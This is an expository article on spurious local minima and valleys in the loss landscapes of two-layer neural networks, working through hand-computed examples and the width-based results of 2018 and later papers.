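# Spurious local minima in two-layer neural networks and the landscape results of 2018

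## What does it mean for a network's loss to have no spurious local minima?

Training a neural network means choosing its weights to make an error function, the loss, small. The standard method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. On a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, this leads to the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and researchers have worried for decades that gradient descent might get stuck at a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points but far above the best value available. In practice, networks often do train to the lowest possible loss, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*. The simplest explanation would be that these bad points do not exist.

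Networks with one hidden layer do have spurious local minima in general, even when there are more neurons than training examples. A group of papers from 2018 proved something weaker than, or different from, the absence of such minima. They showed either that sufficiently wide networks always have a path to the optimum along which the loss never increases, or that training avoids spurious minima under stated conditions.

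### The network and its two risks

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Each of the m terms is one hidden neuron, and m is the width of the network. Neuron i weights the inputs by wᵢ and sums them, applies a fixed function σ, called the activation, and multiplies the result by its output weight aᵢ. The most common activation today is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, was more common in older work. The symbol θ stands for all the weights.

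Given n training examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), the empirical risk with squared loss is the average error on those examples:

L̂(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

The population risk L(θ) = E[(f(x) − y)²] is the expected squared error over the data distribution. Gradient descent on the empirical risk L̂(θ) repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L̂(θ), where η is the step size, and gradient flow is its limit as η shrinks to zero. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time. If no example is used twice, as *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) assumes throughout, the expected step is along the negative gradient of the population risk.

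The empirical risk is the population risk of a distribution that puts equal weight on each training point, so Freeman and Bruna (2016) treat the two side by side in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*. A theorem that holds for every data distribution therefore covers both risks, while a theorem about Gaussian inputs covers only the population risk. A spurious local minimum in one risk need not appear in the other.

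### Minima, saddle points and valleys

A global minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere in some small ball around it, and it is strict if the loss is higher at every other point in the ball. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious, "bad" or "sub-optimal". A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, and a saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

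In a ReLU network, multiplying wᵢ by any positive constant and dividing aᵢ by the same constant leaves f unchanged, so the minima lie on curves of constant loss and none of them is strict. A theorem that rules out only strict spurious minima would therefore be trivially true of such a network. This is why there is interest in spurious valleys, which are whole regions rather than single points. For a given level c, the set of weight settings with loss at most c may have several connected pieces, and a piece that contains no global minimum is a spurious valley. Every continuous path from a spurious valley to a global minimum passes through points with loss above c.

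Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, introduced this definition and observed that a loss has no spurious valleys exactly when every starting point has a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, use the slightly different notion of a basin, which is a closed, bounded set of points surrounded by points with strictly higher loss. A loss without spurious valleys has no bad basins, but the converse fails because a spurious valley can extend to infinity.

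### Four claims

Four statements about a network's loss are easy to confuse:

- (a) Every local minimum is global.
- (b) From every point, a path that never goes uphill leads to a global minimum.
- (c) Gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum.
- (d) The risk becomes convex when one describes an infinitely wide network by the distribution of its neurons.

Claims (a) and (b) are only about the shape of the loss. Claim (c) also depends on the algorithm and on how the starting weights are drawn, and claim (d) is about an idealised network of infinite width.

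### Two losses worked by hand

The smallest case is a network with one neuron, which has input weight w and output weight v, and a data set with one example, x = 1 and y = 1.

With the linear activation σ(z) = z, the empirical risk is the product loss (1 − vw)². It is not convex, because it is 0 at (v, w) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, halfway between them. Its partial derivatives, −2w(1 − vw) and −2v(1 − vw), both vanish only at the origin and where vw = 1. The points where vw = 1 are global minima, since the loss there is 0. The origin is a saddle point, since the loss near it falls along v = w and rises along v = −w. Every local minimum is therefore global, and claim (a) holds.

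Claim (b) also holds, although the points with loss below 1 form two separate pieces, one around each branch of the curve vw = 1. Each piece contains global minima, so neither is a spurious valley. Freeman and Bruna pointed out that if the set of points below every level is connected, the loss has no strict spurious minima, but a loss can also lack them when some of these sets are disconnected. Gradient flow also succeeds on the product loss, because it reaches the saddle only from starts exactly on the line v = −w, which a random draw hits with probability zero.

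Now replace the linear activation by φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, a downward parabola that touches zero at its peak, z = 1. The risk becomes the bump loss

(1 − vφ(w))² = (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)².

At v = w = 1 the loss equals 1. At any nearby point v is still positive, so the term v(w − 1)²/8 is zero or positive and the loss is at least 1. The point is therefore a local minimum. It is spurious because the loss is 0 wherever v(w − 1)² = −8, for instance at v = −1 and w = 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.83, so claim (a) fails.

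Claim (b) still holds. If v moves from 1 to −1 while w stays at 1, the term containing v stays zero and the loss stays at 1. If w then rises from 1 to 3.83 while v stays at −1, the loss is (1 − (w − 1)²/8)², which falls steadily to 0. Similar paths exist from every other point, so the bump loss has no spurious valley, even though it has a ray of spurious minima (w = 1, v > 0).

After a small nudge from the minimum to (1, 1.1), lowering v alone strictly decreases the loss to zero, though v has to reach −800. The original point is still a local minimum, because this route starts at the nudged point, where the loss is slightly above 1, and not at the minimum itself. The gap in a 1995 proof about wide networks is the inference that a point with such a route next to it cannot be a local minimum.

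The two activations differ in how they reach zero. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, proved that the one-neuron, one-example loss (y − vσ(wx))², with x and y non-zero and σ continuous, has no spurious local minimum exactly when σ never takes the value zero at one of its own local minima or maxima. The linear activation meets this condition because it crosses zero, while the parabola φ and z² do not. The ReLU doesn't meet it either: when wx < 0, the neuron outputs zero and small changes to the weights leave the loss at y². Strictly increasing activations meet the condition, and so does z² + 0.01, so a small change to the activation can change the result. The condition does not carry over to larger data sets.

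On the other half of the line w = 1, where v is negative, the bump loss has local maxima. At (−1, 1), for example, the loss is 1, and it is lower at every nearby point with w ≠ 1. Such maxima are rare because the squared loss is convex in the output weights, so a two-layer network can have a local maximum only where every hidden neuron outputs zero on every training example. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) includes a lemma that local maxima occur only where the loss is locally constant. The bump loss is an exception, but outside such cases every critical point is a local minimum or a saddle, as they conclude.

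### Which claims imply which

The bump loss shows that a path that never goes uphill does not guarantee that every local minimum is global. Every local minimum would be global if the path went strictly downhill from every point that is not optimal.

The reverse implication, from (a) to (b), fails because a loss can keep falling along a route to infinity. Consider

F(w) = w²/((w − 1)² + 1).

The only local minimum of F is at w = 0, where F is 0, and it is global. F has a peak of height 2 at w = 2, then decreases towards 1 without reaching it. Yet from w = 3, every path to the optimum must cross the peak, and w grows without bound under gradient descent. F is also the loss of a network with a single neuron, a contrived smooth activation and an output weight fixed at 1.

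A loss is coercive if it grows without bound whenever the weights do, and for a coercive loss claim (a) does imply claim (b). Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, suggest that most losses in machine learning are coercive. That is too optimistic for neural networks, at least without a penalty on large weights, since the product loss equals 1 along the entire line w = 0. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, give the deeper linear example (xyz − 1)². All its local minima are global, but along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the loss decreases towards 1 while y grows without bound. The example proves that such a path exists, but gradient flow cannot follow this one because it keeps x² − y² constant.

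Saddle points are another obstacle to getting from claim (a) to claim (c). Lee and colleagues call a saddle strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction there, meaning that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue. They proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step, has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. So if every local minimum is global, every saddle is strict and the iterates converge, they almost surely converge to a global minimum. But Sun and colleagues warn that neural networks can have saddles that are not strict, and the bump loss has one at (v, w) = (0, 1), where all second derivatives vanish. Almost-sure convergence can also be very slow, as Chi, Lu and Chen (2018) caution in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*.

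Claim (b) gives even less assurance about training, because the path that never goes uphill exists from every start but gradient flow may not follow it. On the bump loss, gradient flow keeps v² − (w − 1)²/2 constant. If v > |w − 1|/√2 at the start, then v never reaches zero, w converges to 1, and training ends on the ray of spurious minima with loss 1. This happens about 30% of the time when the starting values of v and w − 1 come from a distribution that is the same in all directions. From almost every other start, the flow reaches loss 0.

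Training can succeed even when the loss has spurious local minima. If v is drawn only from the negative numbers, gradient flow solves the bump loss with probability one, but all the spurious minima remain. Chizat and Bach (2018) have a similar result for very wide networks in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*. They write that their objective "has many local minima" and then construct gradient flows that avoid them, under conditions on the network and on the starting weights.

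Claim (d) differs from the others because it is almost trivially true. If a distribution describes the neurons, the network's output is linear in that distribution, so any convex loss of the output is convex in the distribution. This is true for every activation and every data set, including those of the bump loss, so it cannot imply claim (a) for a network of finite width. It does not imply claim (b) either, because Venturi and colleagues proved that for most non-polynomial activations some data distributions produce spurious valleys in the population risk at any finite width. Nor does it imply claim (c). Convexity guarantees an improvement if neurons can be removed from one place and put in another, but gradient descent has to move each neuron continuously through the space in between, like the gas particles to which Mei and colleagues compare them.

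### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

Most positive results require an "over-parameterised" network, a term with two meanings in this literature. One compares the width m with the number of training examples n. Li and colleagues use this sense and require m ≥ n, which is a stronger condition than having more weights than examples, the usual meaning among practitioners. A two-layer network with d inputs has m(d + 1) weights, so with 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, ten neurons give more weights than examples, while m ≥ n requires a thousand neurons.

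The other meaning of over-parameterised comes from the teacher-student setting, in which a fixed network with k neurons, the teacher, produces the labels and the trained network, the student, tries to match it. There, a student is over-parameterised when m > k. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) use the word this way in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* and point out that this departs from common usage. In one of their simulations the teacher has 17 neurons, so a student with 19 counts as over-parameterised. The loss there is the population risk under Gaussian inputs, which amounts to an unlimited supply of examples, so no finite width satisfies m ≥ n and guarantees that require it don't apply. Guarantees for m > k don't apply to real data whose labels were not produced by a small network.

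## Does a hidden layer as wide as the training set remove every bad local minimum?

A two-layer network with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples can usually fit the examples exactly, whatever their labels. Its empirical risk can still have spurious local minima, which exist at every width, even with common activations and ordinary inputs. Two papers in the 1990s offered proofs that networks this wide have none, but those proofs are wrong. Claim (b) does hold for m ≥ n, meaning that from every point, including the spurious minima, some path that never goes uphill leads to a global minimum.

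### The rank argument

Let Z be the n × m matrix of hidden-neuron outputs, with one row per example and one column per neuron, so that Zⱼᵢ = σ(wᵢ·xⱼ). Let a be the vector of output weights and y the vector of labels. The predictions are then Za, and the empirical risk is L̂ = (1/n)‖Za − y‖².

1. The gradient of L̂ in the output weights is (2/n)Zᵀe, where e = Za − y is the vector of errors.
2. At a critical point this gradient is zero, so e is orthogonal to every column of Z.
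3. If Z has rank n, which is possible only when m ≥ n, its columns span the whole n-dimensional space, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.
4. So e = 0, the network fits every example exactly, and the point is a global minimum.

The argument uses only the output weights and works for any activation and any labels. It applies to every critical point at which Z has rank n, so it also excludes saddle points there.

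For the sigmoid, Z has rank n at almost every setting of the weights and biases, provided that the inputs differ and each neuron has a bias, a trainable constant added to its weighted sum. This is because the determinant of any n columns is an analytic function of the weights and biases, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Without biases, the rank can stay below n at all weights. For example, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the rows of Z for the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are always linearly dependent, so the rank never exceeds three. With the ReLU, Z can lose rank on a set of positive volume, for instance wherever every neuron outputs zero on the same example.

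A critical point can have non-zero errors where the rank of Z is below n. The bump loss from the previous section is the smallest case. It has m = n = 1, so Z is the single number φ(w), which is zero only at w = 1. All the spurious minima lie on the line w = 1.

### The claim of 1995

Yu and Chen (1995), in *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation learning*, considered n different inputs and a network with n − 1 sigmoid neurons and one "dummy" neuron. They concluded that every sub-optimal equilibrium of the error surface is unstable, and from this they derived a condition for the absence of local minima. Ding and colleagues restated the theorem in 2019. In their version, every local minimum of the empirical risk is global if the hidden width m is at least n, the activation is the sigmoid, and some input coordinate takes a different value on every example.

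Sun and colleagues found the gap in the proof. Yu and Chen correctly showed that arbitrarily close to every point there is another from which a strictly decreasing path leads to a global minimum. By the rank argument, a tiny change to the input weights gives Z rank n. The risk is then a convex function of the output weights with minimum zero, so it decreases along a straight line in the output weights to a global minimum. Yu and Chen then wrongly inferred that the original point cannot be a local minimum, and the bump loss provides a counterexample.

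The abstract's claim, "unstable in the sense of Lyapunov", doesn't follow either. An equilibrium is unstable in this sense if some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it move a fixed distance away. On the bump loss, gradient flow from (v, w) = (1, 1.1) does not take the downhill route and ends at about (0.9975, 1), close to where it started.

Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, trace the claim to a 1991 paper by Poston and colleagues on sigmoid networks. *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1999) gives a counterexample, using a network with three hidden neurons and the four examples of the XOR function, whose label is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network's error surface contains a region of local minima with non-zero error. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and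 Boers added that the original proof works only under an unusual definition of a local minimum.

Despite this correction, Nguyen and Hein still described their 2017 paper, *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, as generalising Yu and Chen's result to deeper networks. They limited their own conclusion to almost every critical point. The exceptions have zero volume, but so do most sets of minima, so bad minima could still lie among the exceptions. Petzka and Sminchisescu then proved that such minima exist in sigmoid networks of arbitrary width, disproving Nguyen and Hein's conjecture that every local minimum is global.

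### A spurious minimum that survives at every width

Three training examples are enough to construct a bad local minimum. The inputs are x = −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 1 and 0, and the model is a sigmoid network with biases and any width m ≥ 2. Every input weight is 0, every bias is −ln 2 and every output weight is 1/m. The sigmoid equals 1/3 at −ln 2, so the network outputs 1/3, the mean label, on every input. The errors are e = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and the empirical risk is 2/9.

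Now change all the weights slightly, and let Δ be the change in the three predictions. The new risk is (1/3)(‖e‖² + 2e·Δ + ‖Δ‖²), which is at least 2/9 if e·Δ is not negative. The old predictions are constant and e sums to zero, so only the new predictions contribute to e·Δ. Neuron i contributes

(aᵢ/3)·[σ(bᵢ − wᵢ) − 2σ(bᵢ) + σ(bᵢ + wᵢ)],

where bᵢ is its bias. The sigmoid is convex on negative inputs, so the bracket is zero or positive, and aᵢ is still positive after a small change. Hence e·Δ ≥ 0, and the point is a local minimum.

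The local minimum is spurious because two steep sigmoids with opposite output weights form a bump that fits the labels arbitrarily closely. The inequality holds for all weights with aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ + |wᵢ| ≤ 0, not just in a tiny neighbourhood of the minimum, so the risk cannot fall below 2/9 until some output weight turns negative or some neuron receives a positive input.

This is a special case of the construction Ding and colleagues used to refute the 1995 claim. In general, they set all the input weights to zero and choose labels that make the error vector orthogonal to the constant vector, each input coordinate and each product of two different coordinates. They also choose the labels so that the error vector's inner products with the squared coordinates have the same sign as σ″ at the chosen bias. When the weights change slightly, the first-order terms then cancel and the second-order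 terms can only raise the risk.

The construction needs these d²/2 + 3d/2 + 1 vectors to be linearly independent, so the number of examples must exceed d²/2 + 3d/2. Two examples are too few when d = 1 because the constant vector and the input vector already span the two-dimensional space of errors, and only a zero error is orthogonal to both.

### What the 2019 theorems cover

The paper contains three existence theorems with different conditions. "Generic" means all choices except those in a set of zero volume.

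| Activation | Network | Examples and inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth near some point where σ, σ′ and σ″ are all non-zero (sigmoid, softplus, Swish) | Any depth and width, with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer | n ≥ 3 and n > d²/2 + 3d/2; generic inputs | Some labels, which depend on the inputs and fill zero volume |
| Linear on some interval (ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU) | Any depth, every hidden layer wider than d | n > d + 1; generic inputs | Generic |
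| Sigmoid | One hidden layer, m ≥ n | d = 1; n ≥ 5 in the introduction, n > 5 in the theorem; generic inputs | A set of positive volume |

The class of smooth activations covered is very broad, since it contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The labels are more restricted, because in the three-example network above the argument works only if the labels at −1 and 1 are exactly equal. The minimum is not strict, so a small change to the labels can destroy it. The example still refutes the 1995 claim, which was about all labels, but it leaves open whether realistic labels produce such minima.

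The bound on the input dimension excludes the standard MNIST training set of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so the theorem would require more than 308,504 examples, and the training set has 60,000. Ding and colleagues leave open whether the bound can be removed.

The sigmoid theorem with one input addresses the complaint about the labels by showing that the labels that produce spurious minima fill a set of positive volume. Its proof merges all the neurons of the wide network into one and shows that, for suitable labels, the one-neuron network has a strict local minimum. Because the minimum is strict, it survives small changes to the data. Splitting the neuron into several copies and dividing its output weight among them then gives a spurious minimum of the wide network. The theorem does not estimate how large the set of labels is.

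For partly linear activations, the reason is simpler. The biases can be chosen so that every neuron operates inside its linear interval on every example. The network is then an affine function of the input, and it remains one after any small change to the weights. The best affine fit to the data is therefore a local minimum. If the labels are not an affine function of the inputs, this minimum has positive error, so it is spurious whenever the network can fit the data exactly. The paper's introduction describes these activations as constant on a segment, but the theorem needs only linearity, so it also covers leaky ReLU, which has no constant piece.

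If every ReLU neuron is active on all three earlier examples, the network is affine on them, and its best fit is again the constant 1/3, with risk 2/9. Yet the two-neuron network max(x + 1, 0) − 2max(x, 0) fits the labels exactly. Unlike the sigmoid minimum, this minimum persists when the labels change, because every labelling has a best affine fit.

Ding and colleagues proved that for only two training examples with distinct one-dimensional inputs, a network with at least two neurons has no spurious local minima if the activation is analytic, non-zero at 0 and has a derivative that never vanishes. The sigmoid meets these conditions. They had conjectured that the same holds for all strictly increasing smooth activations and any number of examples, but their proof failed at three examples and three neurons, which led them to the counterexample. The result for two examples therefore does not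 always carry over to three, even with the same activation.

These theorems show only that spurious minima exist. Ding and colleagues stress that their result does not mean wide networks are hard to train. It means that the absence of spurious minima cannot explain why they train well, at least without further assumptions.

### A path that never goes uphill

Venturi and colleagues had proved a weaker guarantee in 2018. Their theorem covers any continuous activation and any convex loss, and it applies to both the empirical and the population risk. Its condition involves the upper intrinsic dimension, which is the dimension of the linear space spanned by the functions x ↦ σ(w·x) for all input weights w. Functions that agree on the data distribution count as the same.

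On n training examples, a function is a list of n values, so the dimension is at most n. For a polynomial activation, the dimension is finite under every distribution, because a polynomial in w·x combines a fixed set of monomials. With σ(z) = z³ and ten inputs, there are 220 monomials. For any other continuous activation, the dimension is infinite unless the distribution is concentrated on finitely many points.

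The theorem states that the risk has no spurious valleys if m is at least the upper intrinsic dimension. For the empirical risk, m ≥ n is sufficient, with no assumption on the inputs or the labels. For polynomial activations, the theorem also covers the population risk, but the required width grows as d to the power of the degree. Linear and quadratic activations need far fewer neurons.

The proof builds the path explicitly. In the three-example sigmoid network with m = 3, the path starts at the spurious minimum, where all three neurons are identical and each has output weight 1/3.

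1. Shift the output weights from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1, 0, 0). The neurons have the same output, so the predictions do not change and the risk stays at 2/9.
2. Neurons two and three now have output weight zero, so their input weights can move without any effect on the predictions. Move them from 0 to ln 2 and −ln 2.
3. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1 the neurons now output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/5, 1/3, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/3, 1/5). These columns are linearly independent, so Z has rank 3. Move the output weights in a straight line to (63, −30, −30), which gives exactly the labels 0, 1, 0. A fraction t of the way along, the risk is (1 − t)²·2/9.

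In general, if Z has rank r below the intrinsic dimension, r of its columns span the rest. The output weights of the other neurons can therefore shift onto those r neurons without changing any prediction. The input weights of the other neurons can then change, also without affecting predictions, until the rank of Z is as high as possible. The remaining problem is convex in the output weights.

The path can start at a spurious minimum because its first stretch is flat. Step 1 moves along a set of points with the same risk, and the spurious minima are the points of that set at which every output weight is positive. Once an output weight reaches zero, the point is a saddle, with points of lower risk next to it. Gradient descent does not move along the flat stretch, because the gradient there is zero. Petzka and Sminchisescu call a connected set of spurious minima like this one a non-attracting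 region if every neighbourhood of the set contains a point from which a non-increasing path leads to lower risk. They expect the noise in stochastic gradient descent to carry training out of such a region eventually.

In 2026 Ding and colleagues worked out the geometry of these flat sets for smooth activations. They start from a critical point of a narrow network, copy one neuron several times and divide its output weight among the copies in proportions that add up to 1. Every division gives a critical point of the wider network with the same empirical risk, and together these points form a plateau. If the original point is a saddle, every point of the plateau is a saddle. If it is a non-degenerate local minimum, the plateau contains either only saddles or both local minima and saddles.

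Which of the two occurs depends on a matrix that Ding and colleagues call the inner Hessian, which measures how the risk changes as the copies move apart. If the risk curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the copies can always separate in a direction that lowers it, so the whole plateau consists of saddles. If the curvature has the same sign in all directions, the outcome depends on the proportions. In either case, widening the network creates escape directions that the narrow network lacked. The theorem covers only critical points that arise by copying neurons, and a wide network may have others.

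The width condition m ≥ n cannot be relaxed in general. Sun and colleagues cite a result of Li, Ding and Sun that for any n distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are labels and a network with n − 1 neurons whose empirical risk has a strict spurious minimum. That network has a specially chosen activation, so the result does not show that a sigmoid or ReLU network with n − 1 neurons must have such a minimum.

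### Bad valleys at any width

The same paper by Venturi and colleagues also has a result that seems to be the opposite. It applies to the squared loss, at least two inputs and any continuous activation that is non-negative, not a polynomial and does not grow too fast. This includes the ReLU, the softplus and the sigmoid, but not tanh, which takes negative values. For every width m, there is a data distribution whose risk has a spurious valley. For any number M, the labels can be chosen so that the lowest risk in this bad region is at least M above the lowest risk elsewhere, and every path from the region to a global minimum climbs by at least M. The region is an open set, so a random start falls into it with positive probability.

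The proof uses a second measure, the lower intrinsic dimension, which is the number of neurons a network needs to represent every function in the space that the neurons span. If the width is at most half of the lower intrinsic dimension for d − 1 inputs, a bad distribution exists. For non-polynomial activations of this kind, the lower intrinsic dimension is infinite, so a bad distribution exists at every width. The upper dimension, by contrast, is a width that is always sufficient.

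The substance of the theorem is that a valley exists. That the valley can be "arbitrarily bad" follows from rescaling. Multiplying all labels and output weights by s multiplies the squared loss by s² everywhere, so a large enough s makes any valley of positive depth as deep as one likes.

The two theorems are consistent because they fix the width and the data in opposite orders. The theorem for m ≥ n starts with a data set and requires a width large enough for it, while the negative theorem starts with a width and picks a distribution complicated enough to produce spurious valleys at that width. Such a distribution must have an upper intrinsic dimension above m, so it cannot be concentrated on m points or fewer. If it is concentrated on some larger finite number of points, a network with that many neurons again has no spurious valleys. The guarantee for m ≥ n thus applies to a network with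 enough neurons to treat each example separately. Venturi and colleagues warn that the empirical result "illustrates the danger" of studying such wide networks, since its proof uses none of the structure that matters for the population risk.

A well-behaved population risk also does not guarantee a well-behaved empirical one. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) studies nonsmooth objectives whose population version has a benign landscape. It proves that the empirical version has a sharp spurious minimum with a probability that stays above 0.136 as the sample grows, and that the expected number of such minima increases at least polynomially with the sample size. These minima form near saddle points of the population objective.

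The function c|x| − x² illustrates the mechanism. With c = 0 it has a maximum at x = 0, but any positive c, however small, makes that point a local minimum, because c|x| is larger than x² close to zero. Sampling noise produces a c that shrinks with n but is still positive half of the time. The loss of a ReLU network is also nonsmooth, but it would take a separate proof to show whether the same thing happens there.

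### Typical valleys lie low

The bad distributions are worst cases, and Venturi and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for typical starting points. Their theorem covers the squared loss, positively homogeneous activations such as the ReLU, and any data distribution with finite second moments. Each neuron's vector of input weights and bias is drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. Let R be the lowest expected squared error any predictor can achieve. If the hidden width m exceeds a constant times (1/λ)·log(1/(λδ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a path from the random starting point to a risk of at most R + λ along which the risk never increases.

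If the best predictor is an average of neurons with bounded weights, the excess risk at the end of the path is close to 1/m. Doubling the width m then roughly halves the height above R up to which a spurious valley can trap a random start. The theorem does not exclude valleys higher up, but a random start is unlikely to be in one with no downhill path out.

The path changes only the output weights and keeps the random input weights fixed. This makes the problem convex but also limits what the theorem explains. Venturi and colleagues note that training only the output weights usually does worse in practice than training all the weights, and that standard training may succeed with fewer neurons. They describe how much the input weights contribute at a finite width as an open question.

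### How rare are bad minima in narrower ReLU networks?

The rank argument uses only the m output weights. A similar argument that uses the md input weights works at a much smaller width. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the empirical risk of ReLU networks. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive on each training example, so an n × m table of ones and zeros can record which neurons are active on which examples. Each table corresponds to a region of weight space where the predictions are linear in the input weights.

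If the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the md input weights has rank n, then a zero gradient again implies zero error. Rank n is possible only when md ≥ n. Within a region, if the inputs are in general position and no output weight is zero, the rank depends only on the table.

A random table of ones and zeros rarely has strongly dependent rows or columns. Karhadkar and colleagues used this fact to prove that, if m is at least both n/d and a constant times log(n/(εd)), then for generic data all but a fraction ε of the 2ⁿᵐ possible tables are good. In the region of a good table, every critical point where the loss is differentiable and no output weight is zero is a global minimum.

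The ReLU minimum in the three-example network belongs to a bad table. Every neuron is active on every example, so the table is all ones and the derivative matrix has rank 2 instead of 3.

Counting tables has a serious limitation, because most tables correspond to no weights when there are more examples than inputs. With ten examples in general position and two inputs, a neuron can produce only 20 of the 1,024 patterns of activity. With five neurons, the smallest width for which md ≥ n, only about three tables in a billion correspond to any weights. The exceptions could therefore be just 1% of all tables and still include every table that weights can produce.

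Karhadkar and colleagues point this out and draw the firm conclusion only for d ≥ n, where every table is possible. The inputs are then generically linearly independent, so a linear model already fits any labels.

For one-dimensional inputs and neurons with biases, the possible activation patterns can be counted, because each neuron switches between active and silent at a single threshold. With n training examples and m neurons, there are exactly (2n)ᵐ patterns, each corresponding to a region of parameter space. If m ≥ 2n·log(n/ε), then in all but a fraction ε of these regions every local minimum is global, including minima on the boundaries where the loss is not differentiable. With a similar number of neurons for each sign of the output weight, almost every region also contains global minima with zero loss. For 100 examples and ε = 0.01, the bound requires about 1,840 neurons. A width of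 100 is already enough to rule out spurious valleys in the risk, but the larger width gives a stronger conclusion about most regions.

A region can also be large or small, so Karhadkar and colleagues bounded volumes as well. For arbitrary d, they drew all weights from a standard normal distribution and assumed that the data are γ-anticoncentrated. This means that the pattern of active and silent examples produced by a random neuron satisfies any given linear relation with probability at most 1 − γ. If

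m ≥ (8/γ²)·log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1),

the derivative matrix has rank n with probability at least 1 − ε. For mutually orthogonal inputs γ is 1/2, and 1,000 examples with 1,000 inputs need about 380 neurons at ε = 0.01. Examples that lie close together make γ small. Two examples at an angle of 3.6 degrees force it down to 0.02 or less, and the first term alone is then at least 20,000·log(d/ε).

Their experiments suggest that this bound is pessimistic for random data. They drew Gaussian inputs and random initial weights, ran 100 trials for each combination of m, n and d, and recorded how often the derivative matrix had rank n. The width needed for it to reliably have rank n grew linearly with n, with a smaller slope for larger d, and stayed constant when d grew in proportion to n, which matches the n/d rule.

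However, the experiments measure the rank at initialisation, and training moves the weights through other regions, so a small fraction of bad regions does not imply a small chance of ending in one. Their paper left the theory open for input dimensions between 1 and n, the usual case for real data, except for bounds that assume anticoncentration.

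## For which two-layer networks can every local minimum be proved global?

Sigmoid and ReLU networks can have spurious local minima at every width, so proofs of claim (a), that every local minimum is global, must change or restrict the problem. Some use a special activation, one uses only two ReLU neurons and idealised data, and others change the loss. The clearest case is the quadratic activation, σ(z) = z².

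### Quadratic activation

With this activation the network is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀMx = ⟨M, xxᵀ⟩, where M = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

M is a symmetric d × d matrix, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices. The prediction is linear in M, so the squared loss is convex in M, although it is not convex in the weights. Training becomes matrix sensing, the recovery of an unknown matrix from linear measurements. Each xxᵀ is one measurement, as *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) points out.

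Let eⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ be the error on example j, and let S = (1/n) Σⱼ eⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ. If M changes by D, the empirical risk changes by 2⟨S, D⟩ plus a nonnegative term. So any point with S = 0 is a global minimum.

In *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017), Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee proved that S = 0 at every local minimum when only the input weights are trained and the fixed output weights include at least d positive and at least d negative values. The width is therefore at least 2d.

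1. The gradient in wᵢ is 4aᵢSwᵢ. At a local minimum, Swᵢ = 0 for every neuron with a non-zero output weight.
2. If the input weights of the positive neurons span all d dimensions, S sends every vector to zero, so S = 0. The same holds for the negative neurons.
3. Otherwise both groups are rank-deficient. There are at least d positive neurons, so their input weights are linearly dependent, and some numbers uᵢ, not all zero, satisfy Σ aᵢuᵢwᵢ = 0 over this group. Take any direction b and move each wᵢ in the group to wᵢ + tuᵢb. The first-order changes to M cancel, and M changes by exactly t²q·bbᵀ, where q = Σ aᵢuᵢ² is positive.
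4. The risk then changes by 2qt²·bᵀSb plus a term of order t⁴. It cannot fall near a local minimum, so bᵀSb ≥ 0 for every b.
5. For the negative neurons q is negative, so bᵀSb ≤ 0 for every b. Hence S = 0.

The argument also shows that every saddle is strict. The theorem holds for the empirical risk on any data set. The same proof works for the population risk, with an expectation in place of the average over examples.

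A global minimum does not always fit the data exactly. For generic inputs and d ≤ n ≤ d(d + 1)/2, the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ are linearly independent, so S = 0 only if every error is zero. With input dimension 100, 200 neurons can therefore fit 5,050 examples with arbitrary labels. With more examples, a quadratic network of any width has too few degrees of freedom to fit arbitrary labels.

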